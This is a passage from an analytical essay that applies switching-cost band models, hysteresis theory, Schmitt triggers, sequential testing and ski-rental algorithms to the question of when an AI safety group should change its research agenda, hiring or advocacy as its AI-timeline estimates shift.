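The half-width therefore grows with the cube root of the total switching cost, so an eightfold rise in the cost only doubles the width of the band. Even a small switching cost justifies a noticeable band. With σ at 0.1, a switch that loses less than four days of output in each direction (k = l = 0.01) justifies a band from about 45 to 55 per cent.

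Investors who pay transaction costs have a similar band, called a "no-trade region", around the mix of assets they would hold if trading were free. *Transaction Costs, Trading Volume, and the Liquidity Premium* (2011) explains where the cube root comes from. If the region has width δ and each trade costs ε, trading costs are roughly proportional to ε/δ, because a wider region means fewer trades. The loss from holding the wrong mix is proportional to δ². The sum of the two is smallest when δ is proportional to the cube root of ε.

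The same trade-off holds for the safety group. When ρ is small, its long-run loss is proportional to

σ²(k + l)/(4h) + h²/6,

where the first part comes from switching and the second from running the wrong programme. The h that minimises this sum is exactly the one given by the cube-root rule.

By the same sum, a band half as wide as it should be raises the total loss by about 42 per cent, and one twice as wide raises it by 67 per cent. But a group that misjudges its switching costs by a factor of two gets the width wrong by only about a quarter, which adds 5 or 6 per cent to the loss. Misjudging volatility by a factor of two adds 19 to 26 per cent. A group with little time to estimate these inputs should probably spend most of it on volatility.

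Even with the best band, switching costs cause some loss. *A Primer on Portfolio Choice with Small Transaction Costs* (Muhle-Karbe, Reppen and Soner, 2016) compares investors who face constant opportunities with investors whose expected returns vary. Both should have wide no-trade regions and trade much less than they would without costs, but the second kind loses far more because transaction costs prevent it from taking full advantage of good periods. A safety group whose best programme depends on when powerful AI arrives is closer to the second kind, so reducing its switching costs can be worth some effort even if it already has a sensible band.

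### A check against Dixit's figures

Dixit's firm gains P − 1 a year when it is in the market, where P is the price. When P is near 1, the price's volatility of 10 per cent is about 0.1 in absolute terms. We can therefore put the inputs of his central case into the formula, replacing 0.5 with 1.

| Entry cost | Dixit's thresholds | Simplified formula | Width in Dixit's model | Width from the formula |
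|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.766 to 1.467 | 0.718 to 1.382 | 0.701 | 0.664 |
| 0.4 | 0.871 to 1.166 | 0.859 to 1.151 | 0.295 | 0.293 |

The formula makes the band about 5 per cent too narrow in the central case and less than 1 per cent too narrow when the entry cost is low. Both of Dixit's thresholds are higher than the formula's, mainly because volatility in his model grows in proportion to the price. For a tenfold cut in the entry cost, the cube-root rule predicts a band 54 per cent narrower, compared with 58 per cent in the full solution of Dixit's model.

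Dixit (1991), in *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis*, applied approximations of this general kind to investment and to menu costs, the costs a firm incurs when it changes its prices. He used the formulas to explain why hysteresis is important even when a decision is only slightly irreversible. In the menu-cost model, hysteresis was two orders of magnitude larger than under the assumptions of two earlier treatments.

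### Bands for three kinds of pivot

The switching costs in the table are guesses meant to reflect how the pivots differ. The cost of a hiring pivot is half a team-year in each direction. For an advocacy pivot, the cost is only 0.05 team-years (under three weeks) to start, but 0.75 (nine months of output) to withdraw a public warning, because the organisation loses credibility.

| Pivot | k | l | σ | ρ | Half-width h | Start at | Stop at |
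|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.161 | 66% | 34% |
| Agenda | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.223 | 72% | 28% |
| Agenda | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.252 | 75% | 25% |
| Hiring | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.206 | 71% | 29% |
| Hiring | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.350 | 85% | 15% |
| Advocacy | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.190 | 67% | 29% |
| Advocacy | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.300 | 62% | 3% |

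These bands are wide. A research group that puts the probability of short timelines at 60 per cent, but has a programme designed for long ones, should keep that programme in every agenda case, even though the other programme is better by more than a month of work a year. At 80 per cent, it should switch in all of them. In the long-horizon case, a group that starts at 50 per cent should change agenda only if its probability moves by at least 16 points. If that probability has a volatility of 10 points a year, a 16-point move would be large for one year but ordinary over three.

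Doubling the switching cost, from the agenda figure to the hiring figure, widens the long-horizon band by 28 per cent, close to the 26 per cent that the cube-root rule predicts. Doubling the volatility widens it by 57 per cent.

Different pivots at one organisation can therefore need different thresholds. At a probability of 68 per cent and ρ = 0.05, the group should change its agenda and its public message but should not yet replace its staff. That may be awkward, because a new agenda often needs new people. A group that can't change its agenda without replacing staff should add the costs of both changes and treat them as one pivot.

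### Why a shorter horizon widens the band

In the agenda and hiring cases, a group with little time left should require stronger evidence before pivoting than a group with more time. When ρ rises from 0.05 to 0.5, the start threshold rises from 66 to 72 per cent for an agenda pivot and from 71 to 85 per cent for a hiring pivot.

The equation for the half-width explains why. We can rewrite it as

h = ρ(k + l)/2 + tanh(θh)/θ.

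The first part is the half-width the band would have if p stayed constant from now on. A pivot that takes 0.25 team-years must then gain at least 0.25ρ a year to make up for that time. With ρ = 0.05, that is 0.0125 a year, so the group breaks even at a probability of 51.25 per cent. With ρ = 0.5, the group must make up the same time in a tenth as long, so it breaks even only at 62.5 per cent.

The second part is the option premium, the extra evidence the group should demand because p may move back. This part shrinks when the horizon is shorter, because the evidence has less time to reverse and the group has less time to use what it learns by waiting. In the agenda case it falls from 14.8 points to 9.8, but the break-even part rises from 1.25 points to 12.5, so the total still rises.

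| Pivot | ρ | Break-even part | Option premium | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 0.05 | 1.25 points | 14.8 points | 16.1 points |
| Agenda | 0.5 | 12.5 points | 9.8 points | 22.3 points |
| Hiring | 0.05 | 2.5 points | 18.1 points | 20.6 points |
| Hiring | 0.5 | 25 points | 10.0 points | 35.0 points |

Someone who thinks the work can matter for only two more years therefore has less reason to wait for more information, but more reason not to switch at all. The cube-root rule leaves out ρ, so it doesn't capture this effect. Its half-width of 0.155 for the agenda pivot is nearly right at ρ = 0.05 but about 30 per cent too small at ρ = 0.5.

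The advocacy pivot behaves differently because withdrawing the warning loses the group far more output than issuing it. As ρ rises, the midpoint of the band falls from 48 to 33 per cent. The start threshold drops from 67 to 62 per cent, because issuing the warning loses little output and the group is now less likely ever to withdraw it. The stop threshold falls almost to zero because, with two years left, a group that has lost nine months of output to a withdrawal has little time to benefit from the better message.

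If the horizon is short enough, some switches are never worthwhile. Even if the group becomes certain that timelines are long, withdrawing the warning gains only 0.5 team-years a year, so it takes 18 months to recover the switching cost of 0.75 team-years. If ρ is above two-thirds, the total gain is less than that cost, so by this calculation the group should never withdraw the warning. The calculation ignores any harm that a mistaken warning does to other people. Likewise, a hiring pivot with a switching cost of half a team-year is never worthwhile if ρ is above 1.

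One-way switching of this kind also appears in a model with unequal costs and a mean-reverting state. In *Optimal Two-Mode Switching with Setup Costs for a Controlled Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Process*, Xia and Yao (2026) consider a company that chooses between two intensities of advertising. The higher intensity costs more to run but builds more customer goodwill. Depending on the costs and other inputs, the company should switch back and forth at two thresholds, switch in only one direction, or settle permanently in one mode. The advantage of staying in the more intense mode has an upper limit however much goodwill the company has, just as the safety group's advantage can't exceed half a team-year per year.

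### Volatility near certainty

The formula assumes that p is equally volatile at every value. That can't be right near 0 or 100 per cent, where a rational belief should move little on average.

*Sequential tracking of an unobservable two-state Markov process under Brownian noise* (Muravlev, Urusov and Zhitlukhin, 2019) solves a switching problem in which volatility falls in this way. A hidden state jumps between two values, and an observer who sees only noisy data tries to match it. The observer is penalised for every moment spent on the wrong value and for every switch. The best policy again has two thresholds, unless the fixed penalty for a switch exceeds a certain limit, in which case the observer should never switch.

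In their numerical example, the observer should switch when the probability of the other state reaches 82 per cent. With matching inputs, the constant-volatility formula gives 87 per cent and a band about a sixth too wide. Some of that difference may also arise because the hidden state in their model keeps changing, which makes the observer's belief drift back towards 50 per cent.

If the hidden fact never changes, their equation for the belief p has no such drift, and its volatility is proportional to p(1 − p). We can solve the safety group's problem again on that assumption, keeping the volatility at its old value when p is 50 per cent and letting it fall as p approaches 0 or 100 per cent.

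| Pivot | σ at 50% | ρ | Band with constant volatility | Band with falling volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 0.1 | 0.05 | 34% to 66% | 35% to 65% |
| Agenda | 0.1 | 0.5 | 28% to 72% | 29% to 71% |
| Agenda | 0.2 | 0.05 | 25% to 75% | 27% to 73% |
| Hiring | 0.1 | 0.05 | 29% to 71% | 31% to 69% |
| Hiring | 0.1 | 0.5 | 15% to 85% | 18% to 82% |
| Advocacy | 0.1 | 0.05 | 29% to 67% | 31% to 67% |
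| Advocacy | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3% to 62% | 9% to 62% |

The correction is only one or two percentage points for thresholds in the middle of the range, so the simple formula is good enough there. It matters most for the stop threshold of the short-horizon advocacy pivot, which triples from 3 to 9 per cent. A group should not use the simple formula for any threshold below about 20 per cent or above about 80 per cent.

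Investors' no-trade regions also narrow as the ideal fraction of wealth held in shares approaches 0 or 100 per cent. *The dual optimizer for the growth-optimal portfolio under transaction costs* (2010) gives a half-width of approximately (¾q²(1 − q)²λ)^(1/3), where q is the ideal fraction and λ is the transaction cost. This has the same cube root and factor of ¾ as the safety group's rule, with q(1 − q) in place of volatility. If the cost is 1 per cent, an investor whose ideal is 50 per cent should let the fraction range from about 42 to 58 per cent. For an ideal of 90 per cent, the range is about 86 to 94 per cent.

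### Which inputs are guesses

All of the inputs are partly guesses. Volatility (σ) is the easiest to check, since a group can measure it from its own filtered estimates. The value of 0.1 used here is fairly low. A belief at 50 per cent that news will settle over ten years typically has a σ of 0.16, which would widen the band for the long-horizon agenda to between 28 and 72 per cent. How the estimate moves is also an assumption. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* criticises earlier models for choosing a convenient random process and warns that policy conclusions drawn from them may be misleading.

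The advantage of running the right programme is harder to measure. If the wrong programme produces three-quarters of a team-year instead of half, the advantage halves, which widens the band as much as doubling both switching costs would. The band for the long-horizon agenda then becomes as wide as the band for hiring.

A larger problem is the assumption that the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Suppose the wrong programme loses 0.75 team-years a year if timelines are short but only 0.25 if they are long. The yearly advantage of the short-timeline programme becomes

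0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Under the simple formula, the width stays the same but the midpoint falls to 25 per cent, so the agenda band runs from 9 to 41 per cent. A group at 45 per cent should be running the short-timeline programme, whatever it was doing before. Doubling the switching costs moves each threshold by less than 5 points, whereas this change moves both by 25. Two organisations with identical forecasts and switching costs could therefore disagree about whether to pivot because they disagree about which mistake is worse.

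The model also treats ρ as independent of p. If the arrival of powerful AI would end the period in which the work can matter, a group that becomes more confident in short timelines should also expect that period to end sooner. The hazard would then be higher near the start threshold than near the stop threshold. Compared with a constant hazard set between those two values, this would probably raise both thresholds for an agenda or hiring pivot, since the group would have less time to recoup the cost of starting and more time to recoup the cost of going back.

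## Deadlines, sudden jumps and evidence that comes only from acting

The investor in McDonald and Siegel's model can wait forever, but a safety organisation may have to act before a parliament votes on a bill or a company finishes designing its next model. Evidence may also arrive too late to use, or be available only to groups that have already started the new work.

### When the opportunity can expire

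In the example of a pivot that costs 100, the new work is worth 220 if timelines are short and 20 if they are long. If a year's delay loses 20 per cent of that value, the group should pivot at once only if the probability it assigns to short timelines, p, is above 64.5 per cent. If the delay loses 50 per cent instead, a delayed pivot is worth 110 under short timelines, a gain of only 10 after the cost, so the expected gain from waiting is 10p. Pivoting now gains 200p − 80, which is larger if p is above 42.1 per cent. The pivot breaks even at 40 per cent, so the group has almost no reason to delay once p is above that level.

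A 50 per cent chance of losing the whole opportunity does less harm than a certain loss of half its value, because the group still has its 100 if the opportunity disappears. If the opportunity has a 50 per cent chance of surviving the year intact, waiting gains 0.5 × 120p = 60p, and the threshold is 57.1 per cent. Only the chance of expiry under short timelines matters, since the group would not pivot under long ones. That chance is probably higher than the overall chance, because the arrival of powerful AI could itself end the opportunity.

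In McDonald and Siegel's model, a constant hazard of losing the opportunity works like a higher discount rate. Adding the hazard to the discount rate r in the formula for β gives the results below for a pivot that costs 100, with r at 4 per cent, no drift and a volatility of 20 per cent.

| Yearly hazard | β | Total benefits at which to pivot | Yearly benefit that breaks even | Yearly benefit at which to pivot |
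|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 200 | 4 | 8 |
| 5% | 2.68 | 160 | 9 | 14.4 |
| 10% | 3.19 | 146 | 14 | 20.4 |
| 20% | 4.00 | 133 | 24 | 32 |
| 50% | 5.72 | 121 | 54 | 65.4 |

With a hazard of 20 per cent, the group should pivot once the benefits are worth 1.33 times the cost, instead of twice. This is consistent with the two-way model, in which a shorter horizon made the group demand stronger evidence, because V, the value of the pivot's benefits, already allows for the chance that those benefits will soon end.

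The last two columns restate the triggers as yearly benefits, assuming that the same event ends both the opportunity and the benefits. Without a hazard, 8 a year is worth 8/0.04 = 200. With a 20 per cent hazard, the group needs 32 a year to reach 32/0.24 = 133. Most of the increase from 8 to 32 is needed to recover the cost before the benefits end. The margin above break-even, which reflects the value of waiting, falls from 100 per cent to 33.

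With a fixed deadline, unlike a constant hazard, the margin by which the benefits of pivoting must exceed the cost shrinks as the date approaches. On the last day, the group should pivot if the benefits exceed the cost at all, because it can no longer wait.

### When a rival may act first

A competitor can also end an opportunity. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* considers two AGI developers that would suffer equally if either released a disastrous system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a system costs 10, the system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, a catastrophe would cost each developer 100, and the first to release takes the whole prize if its system is safe. A developer that counts its expected loss from a catastrophe should release only if the prize is above 120. But if it expects its rival to release anyway, holding back would not lower the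 risk of catastrophe, so it will release for any prize above 20.

Doubling the damage from the catastrophe raises the first figure to 220 and leaves the second at 20. The paper calls the range between the two figures the "suicide region", because competition there leads developers to release systems at an expected loss. Its thresholds compare payoffs at the moment of release and don't depend on volatility, so they can't show how much waiting would be worth without a rival.

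Safety organisations rarely face this kind of contest. If another group publishes the same safety test first, the test still exists, and the slower group has only lost a reason to pivot. Delay does more harm when only one organisation can fill a role, such as advising a government on a particular bill.

### When evidence arrives in jumps

In the models behind the band, evidence changes in small steps, so a group whose estimate is rising always passes through its threshold. Progress in AI has been less smooth. *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence* (Gries and Naudé, 2022) points to the Lighthill Report of 1973, which found that AI research in Britain had not had the major impact its supporters promised. Investment then collapsed. The paper traces the present boom to breakthroughs around 2006 in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks.

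Gries and Naudé model a firm or government agency that does research towards AGI and must decide when to launch a system. The profit it could make from a launch stays the same until a breakthrough raises it or a backlash lowers it. Both come at random times and vary in size. The firm should launch when the profit reaches a threshold, but a large breakthrough can raise the profit straight past it, which they call overshooting.

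More frequent or larger jumps can bring the launch forward or delay it, depending on how far breakthroughs outweigh backlashes. The exact threshold is a poor guide for other decisions because it rises with the firm's past research spending, which is a sunk cost by the time of the launch.

The firm benefits from overshooting because it launches with more profit than it required. A safety group may fare worse, because the breakthrough that resolves its doubts about timelines may also leave too little time for the new work.

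Suppose that in any year a breakthrough has an 18 per cent chance of happening if timelines are short and a 2 per cent chance if they are long. A group at 50 per cent should move to 90 per cent after a breakthrough and to about 46 per cent after a quiet year. Four quiet years would take it to 33 per cent, just below the 34 per cent at which the long-horizon agenda model says to stop the short-timeline programme. A breakthrough in the fifth year would then take it to 82 per cent. (The 34 per cent figure assumes smooth movement, so it is only approximate here.)

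This group's estimate never passes through the sixties, where the group would have started the programme under the model. The group also couldn't detect the problem from the estimate's volatility, which is about 13 points in the first year and would be normal for an estimate that moved smoothly.

The value of waiting depends on how much the group can still do after the jump. In the 100/220/20 example with a 20 per cent loss from delay, suppose short timelines create an even chance that the news comes too late for the work. The expected gain from waiting then falls from 76p to 38p, and the threshold drops from 64.5 to 49.4 per cent. If the news always comes too late, waiting gains nothing and the threshold returns to 40 per cent.

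### When the uncertainty will not resolve in time

Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, argues that we are in roughly this position. He thinks uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive is very unlikely to be resolved until the events are upon us, when only blunt, hurried responses will still be possible. He compares a minister who picks a convenient timeline to the mayor of a town beside a volcano. If the volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year, the mayor can't plan as if it won't, even though it probably won't. In a later interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he warns against treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

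News can be worth waiting for even if it doesn't settle the question. In the 100/220/20 example, news that is right 80 per cent of the time could justify a year's delay. But if the news is right less than about 62 per cent of the time and the pivot already looks worthwhile, waiting a year is never better than pivoting now. Much AI news is probably less reliable than that, although several years of weak evidence can add up to something stronger.

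Groups can still have good reason to keep their slow projects. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact and that there is about a one in five chance of transformative AI arriving within that time, so a book started now loses only about a fifth of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain their best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines, because it is often several times better than their second best.

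A one in five chance spread evenly over five years is a hazard of about 4.4 per cent a year. At that rate, the McDonald and Siegel trigger is still about 1.6 times the cost of the pivot. So on Ord's probabilities, a deadline removes only part of the value of waiting. The stronger argument against waiting is that the group may learn too little from it.

Some readers of the essay expect AI much sooner, including one commenter who gave a 50 per cent chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years. On that estimate, a book that automation would make useless loses half its expected value. The commenter thought most people should focus on short timelines, partly because work designed for them usually stays useful if AI takes longer. Ord adds that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which favours direct work today and can matter more than the risk of finishing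 too late.

### When a group can learn only by trying

A group has to let some of its mathematicians try designing safety tests to find out whether they would be any good at it, because it can't learn that from the news.

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) models a company that can adopt AI fully, run a limited pilot or wait. Full adoption costs 2 and brings in income at once, but the company captures only part of any later improvement in AI because its system is built around today's models. A pilot costs 0.12 and brings in no income, but unlike waiting, it makes the company better at using AI. After either a pilot or waiting, the company sees how far AI has improved and can then adopt or give up.

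The table gives the value of each choice in five of the paper's cases. AI capability today is 1.

| Expected future capability | Share of improvement captured | Adopt now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

A pilot beats waiting only if the extra skill adds more to the value of the later decision than the pilot costs. At an expected capability of 1.8, the skill adds 0.223, nearly twice the cost. At 1.4 it adds only 0.017, so waiting is better.

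Faster progress can also be a reason to delay full adoption. When the company captures 20 per cent of later improvements, raising the expected capability from 1.8 to 2.4 adds 0.609 to the value of a pilot but only 0.114 to the value of adopting now. At an expected capability of 1.8, the company should adopt at once if the system is adaptable enough to capture at least 48 per cent of the improvement. Similarly, a safety group has more reason to commit early to tests it can adapt to future models than to tests that work on only one.

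Tewari chose these numbers to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from real companies. He works for an investment firm that specialises in AI and business software, and he discloses that he may hold investments affected by the paper's themes. The model also assumes that the company knows in advance how much it will learn from a pilot. It leaves out the possibility that the pilot shows the whole project is a mistake, which may be what a safety group most needs to know.

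We can add that possibility to the 100/220/20 example by changing what the group is unsure about. Suppose the new work is worth 220 if the team turns out to be good at it and 20 if not, and p is the probability that the team is good. A year's delay still loses 20 per cent of the value. Waiting now teaches the group nothing, but a pilot that costs 10 will give the answer within the year. At p = 50 per cent:

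- Committing at once has an expected gain of 20.
- Waiting gains nothing, because the group would know no more in a year and the delayed pivot would no longer be worth its cost.
- The pilot has an expected gain of 0.5 × 76 − 10 = 28.

The pilot is the best choice when p is between about 13 and 56 per cent. Below that range the group should keep its old programme, and above it the group should commit at once. A less reliable pilot would be the best choice over a narrower range of p.

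The group must also retain what it learns after the pilot ends. Tewari warns that a polished demonstration may leave the company with no skill it can use later. He adds that a company should decide beforehand which results would lead it to adopt and which to stop, or the pilot can become a permanent expense.

### When to stop research that has not yet succeeded

A firm that starts a research project doesn't know when the project will succeed. In Weeds's main example of such a firm, a discovery takes two years on average, and the value of the prize has a volatility of 20 per cent. If the firm breaks even on its running costs when the prize is worth 1, it should start research when the prize rises to 2.36 and stop when it falls to 1.06. With the same inputs, Dixit's model gives thresholds of 1.31 and 0.80.

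The firm stops searching while it still expects a profit because a discovery would use up its one chance at the prize. If the prize is worth little today, the firm may do better to pause the search until the prize is worth more.

That argument is weaker for a safety group with a deadline. In this example, a firm with no set-up cost starts and stops at the same value, 1.54. A 20 per cent yearly chance that the prize disappears before anyone wins it lowers that value to 1.13. A group facing that risk has much less to gain by saving a discovery for later, so it should keep going in conditions that would make a patient firm pause.

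### How fast to expand

A group that has run a successful pilot still has to decide how fast to expand it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a firm that is expanding a new technology and can't undo the expansion. The firm learns both from spreading the technology and from waiting. The two kinds of learning can depend on each other, because a side effect may appear only after many people have used the technology for a long time.

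In their model, a regulator does not know everything the firm knows, and the firm may care less than the public about possible harm. The policy with the best guaranteed result is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much the firm may expand in each period and is adjusted as evidence arrives. It is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would always want to keep following later. A firm that expands more slowly than the cap allows gives up some early benefits but does less damage if bad news arrives.

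The result is about regulating a firm and doesn't prove that a safety group should limit its own growth, but the two kinds of learning apply to the group as well. Two researchers trying a new agenda for a year may discover that the methods work without learning whether the group could manage twenty people doing the same work. If all twenty switched at once, the group would learn about management sooner, but it would incur most of the switching cost before it knew whether the methods worked.

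## Deadbands, Schmitt triggers and waiting periods as decision rules

A group deciding whether to start, expand or drop a programme usually works from an estimate that it revises every month or quarter. Each revision contains some error, so the group needs a rule for when to act on one. Engineers have the same problem with thermostats and electronic circuits, and computer scientists have studied rules that need no forecast.

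### Thermostats and Schmitt triggers

A simple thermostat turns the heating on when a room cools to 19°C and off when it reaches 21°C. Between those temperatures, a range called the deadband, it leaves the heating as it is. At 20°C the heating may be on or off, depending on which of the two limits the room last reached. With a single setting of 20°C, the heating would switch on and off repeatedly as the room cooled and warmed slightly.

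Engineers call this rapid switching "chatter". In electronics, the usual cause is noise. A comparator is a circuit whose output is high when its input voltage is above a threshold and low when it is below. Suppose the threshold is 2.5 volts, and the input rises slowly from 2 to 3 volts with random noise of up to 0.3 volts in either direction. While the underlying voltage is between 2.2 and 2.8 volts, noise can carry the input across the threshold many times, although the underlying voltage crosses it only once.

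The Schmitt trigger prevents this by feeding part of the output back to the input, which moves the threshold away from the signal after each switch. If the output goes high at 2.9 volts, for example, the threshold might drop to 2.1. Noise would then have to lower the input by 0.8 volts to reverse the switch, but it can lower it by at most 0.6.

An organisation with a single threshold can chatter too. Suppose a group's considered view stays at 50 per cent, but its monthly estimates have a random error of about 5 points. If it pivots whenever an estimate crosses 50, it will pivot about six times a year with no new information. If it pivots one way only above 55 and back only below 45, it will pivot about twice a year. With triggers at 60 and 40, it will pivot about once every four years.

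### Noise and switching costs

The designer of a Schmitt trigger makes the gap between its two thresholds a little wider than the noise, so a cleaner signal would allow a narrower gap and a perfect one would need no gap. In Dixit's model, better measurement would not remove the band, because the firm already sees the price exactly. It waits because switching is expensive and the price may turn back. A heating engineer has to allow for some noise in the temperature readings and for the wear that frequent starts cause in a boiler.

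If a safety organisation adds a gap for noisy estimates to the gap for switching costs, it will respond more slowly to real news as well as to errors. In the long-horizon agenda case, switching costs alone justified a band from 34 to 66 per cent, and another ten points at each end for noise would widen it to 24 to 76. If the group's considered view starts at 50 per cent and has a volatility of 10 points a year, it will take 2.6 years on average to leave the narrower band and 6.8 years to leave the wider one.

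The group should therefore filter the noise out of its estimates first, then set the deadband according to its switching costs. Averaging the estimates of five people whose errors are independent cuts an error of 5 points to about 2 without adding any delay.

### Smoothing

A group with only one forecaster can average over time instead. In exponential smoothing, the group keeps a running figure and each month moves it part of the way, say a third, towards the new estimate. This also cuts a random error of 5 points to about 2, but the running figure lags two months behind a steady trend.

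A sudden jump shows the delay more clearly. Suppose a breakthrough takes a steady estimate from 50 per cent to 75. The running figure will be 58, 64 and 68 over the next three months, so it passes a trigger of 66 two months later than the raw estimate. If the group moved the figure only a tenth of the way towards the latest estimate each month, the error would fall to about 1 point, but the figure would take ten months to pass the trigger.

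Smoothing makes sense for errors the group cannot identify. But a running average gives strong evidence the same weight as a week of pessimism, so when the group has strong evidence for a change in its estimate, it should accept the whole change at once.

### Minimum dwell times

*Online Energy Generation Scheduling for Microgrids with Intermittent Energy Sources and Co-Generation* (2012) describes steam-powered generators that must stay on for a minimum period after starting and off for a minimum period after stopping, whatever the signal. An organisation could adopt a similar limit, called a minimum dwell time, by ruling out another pivot for 12 months after each one.

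The group with a single threshold of 45 per cent, which pivoted five times between September 2024 and February 2026, would have pivoted only twice under this rule. It would have switched to the early programme after o1, ignored the plateau reports and switched to the late programme in September 2025, when its estimate was 43 per cent. Each pivot loses 4.8 months of output, so the group would have lost 9.6 months instead of 24. But when its estimate rose to 55 per cent in February 2026, it would have had to keep running the late programme for another seven months.

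A dwell time limits the number of pivots but does not improve the decisions behind them. This group still changed programme in September 2025 because its estimate was two points below a threshold. The rule also does most harm when the evidence is strongest. In the team-year model, a group that pivots and then immediately becomes certain it chose wrongly will lose half a team-year over the next 12 months, twice the loss from an agenda pivot. It would be sensible to allow an exception for overwhelming evidence and to write down beforehand what would count, since almost any news can look exceptional when it arrives.

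### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed sequential testing for quality control in factories. An inspector who uses it stops testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough in either direction, instead of testing a fixed number of items.

A safety group could use the test to choose between two hypotheses, that timelines are short and that they are long. For each new signal, it calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that signal if timelines are short divided by the probability of seeing it if they are long. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds of short timelines. The group adds up the logarithms of these ratios and stops when the total reaches an upper or a lower bound. If it accepts a 5 per cent chance of error each way, the upper bound is

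ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94,

and the lower bound is −2.94. A signal that doubles the odds adds ln 2, or 0.69, and one that halves them subtracts the same amount. A lead of four signals gives a total of 2.77, which is just short, so the signals for one side must outnumber those for the other by five.

If each signal is right two-thirds of the time, the group will need 14 signals on average to reach a lead of five, or a little over a year at one a month. A test with a fixed number of signals would need nearly 30 for the same accuracy. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer signals on average than waiting for a set lead. But if each signal is right only 55 per cent of the time, the lead has to be 15, and the group will need about 136 signals, which would take more than 11 years at one a month.

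A 5 per cent error rate is much too strict for most pivots. Starting from even odds, a total of 2.94 means a probability of 95 per cent. The long-horizon agenda model has a trigger of 66 per cent, and one signal that doubles the odds is enough to pass it, raising the probability from 50 to 67 per cent. The short-horizon hiring pivot has a trigger of 85 per cent and needs three more such signals for the pivot than against it. The 5 per cent level is a statistical convention unrelated to switching costs. A group can still add up evidence with Wald's method, using bounds that match its own triggers.

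The calculation also assumes that the signals are independent, which was not quite true of the plateau reports of November 2024.

### A rule that needs no forecast

In the ski-rental problem, a skier doesn't know how many days she will ski. She can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10. A simple rule is to rent for nine days and buy on the tenth, when her total rent would otherwise equal the purchase price. If she stops skiing within nine days, she has paid no more than she had to. If she continues, she pays 9 + 10 = 19, when she could have paid 10 by buying skis on the first day. If skis cost b, the most she can pay is 2b − 1, and her total is always less than twice the best cost in hindsight.

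No fixed buying day has a better guarantee than day b. Suppose she buys on day k and the season ends that evening. She has paid k − 1 + b, and the least she could have paid is the smaller of k and b. If k is at most b, the ratio of the two costs is 1 + (b − 1)/k, which is smallest when k equals b. If k is greater than b, the ratio is (k − 1 + b)/b, which grows as k moves past b. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (2026) credits this result to Karlin and colleagues in 1988. A skier who chooses her buying day at random, with suitable probabilities, can lower the expected ratio to e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, according to *Learning-Augmented Ski Rental with Discrete Distributions* (2025).

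For a safety group, the rent is the output it loses by staying with its current programme, and the price is the switching cost. The group should pivot when its accumulated loss from staying equals the switching cost. It has to judge how much it is losing now, but it doesn't have to predict how its estimate will change. In the team-year model, a group that assigns a 70 per cent probability to short timelines but runs the long-timeline programme loses 0.2 team-years a year. If the switching cost is 0.25 team-years, the accumulated loss reaches that amount after 15 months.

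A skier can use a forecast to adjust her buying day without relying on it entirely. *Learning-Augmented Ski Rental with Discrete Distributions* notes that Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina proposed thresholds of this kind in 2018. For example, the skier might buy on day 5 if she expects a long season and on day 20 if she expects a short one. When a forecast of a long season is right, she pays 14 instead of 19. If the season instead ends on day 5, she pays 14 when renting would have cost 5, which is 2.8 times the best cost. If she expects a short season and it turns out long, she pays 29, so using the forecast raises her worst case from 1.9 to 2.9 times the best cost.

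*Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) found in simulations that its forecast-based rules consistently beat the break-even rule on average. But skis cost 100 days' rent in those simulations and seasons lasted up to 1,000 days, so about nine seasons in ten were long enough to justify buying, which favours any rule that tends to buy early.

### Switching back and forth

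The skier buys only once, but a group that changes its programme may want to change back. The 2012 study of generators gives a rule for this case, called CHASE, for a small power network that can run its own generator or buy electricity from the grid. The network keeps a running total of how much it would have saved by using the generator. The total can't fall below zero or rise above the cost of starting the generator, which is the full cost of starting and stopping because stopping is free. The network starts the generator when the total reaches the upper limit and stops it when the total reaches zero. This rule is also a band, but it uses accumulated loss instead of the current estimate.

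Following the decision rule CHASE never costs more than three times the lowest cost possible in hindsight. *Stay or Switch* (Zhai, Chau and Chen, 2019) extends CHASE to households choosing between electricity plans and proves that no deterministic rule can guarantee a lower multiple. This matches a general result cited in *Pricing Online Decisions* (2015) that the best guarantee for m states is 2m − 1, which is three when there are two states.

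The factor of three comes from a whipsaw, in which the news always turns against whichever programme the group is running. Suppose an agenda pivot takes 0.25 team-years in each direction, so a round trip takes 0.5. The group loses 0.5 team-years on the first programme before it switches, 0.25 in switching, another 0.5 on the new programme and 0.25 in going back. The total is 1.5 team-years, three times the 0.5 it would have lost by staying on either programme throughout. *Competitive Prediction-Aware Online Algorithms for Energy Generation Scheduling in Microgrids* (2022) describes the same worst case for a generator, with demand at zero whenever the generator is on and at its maximum whenever it is off.

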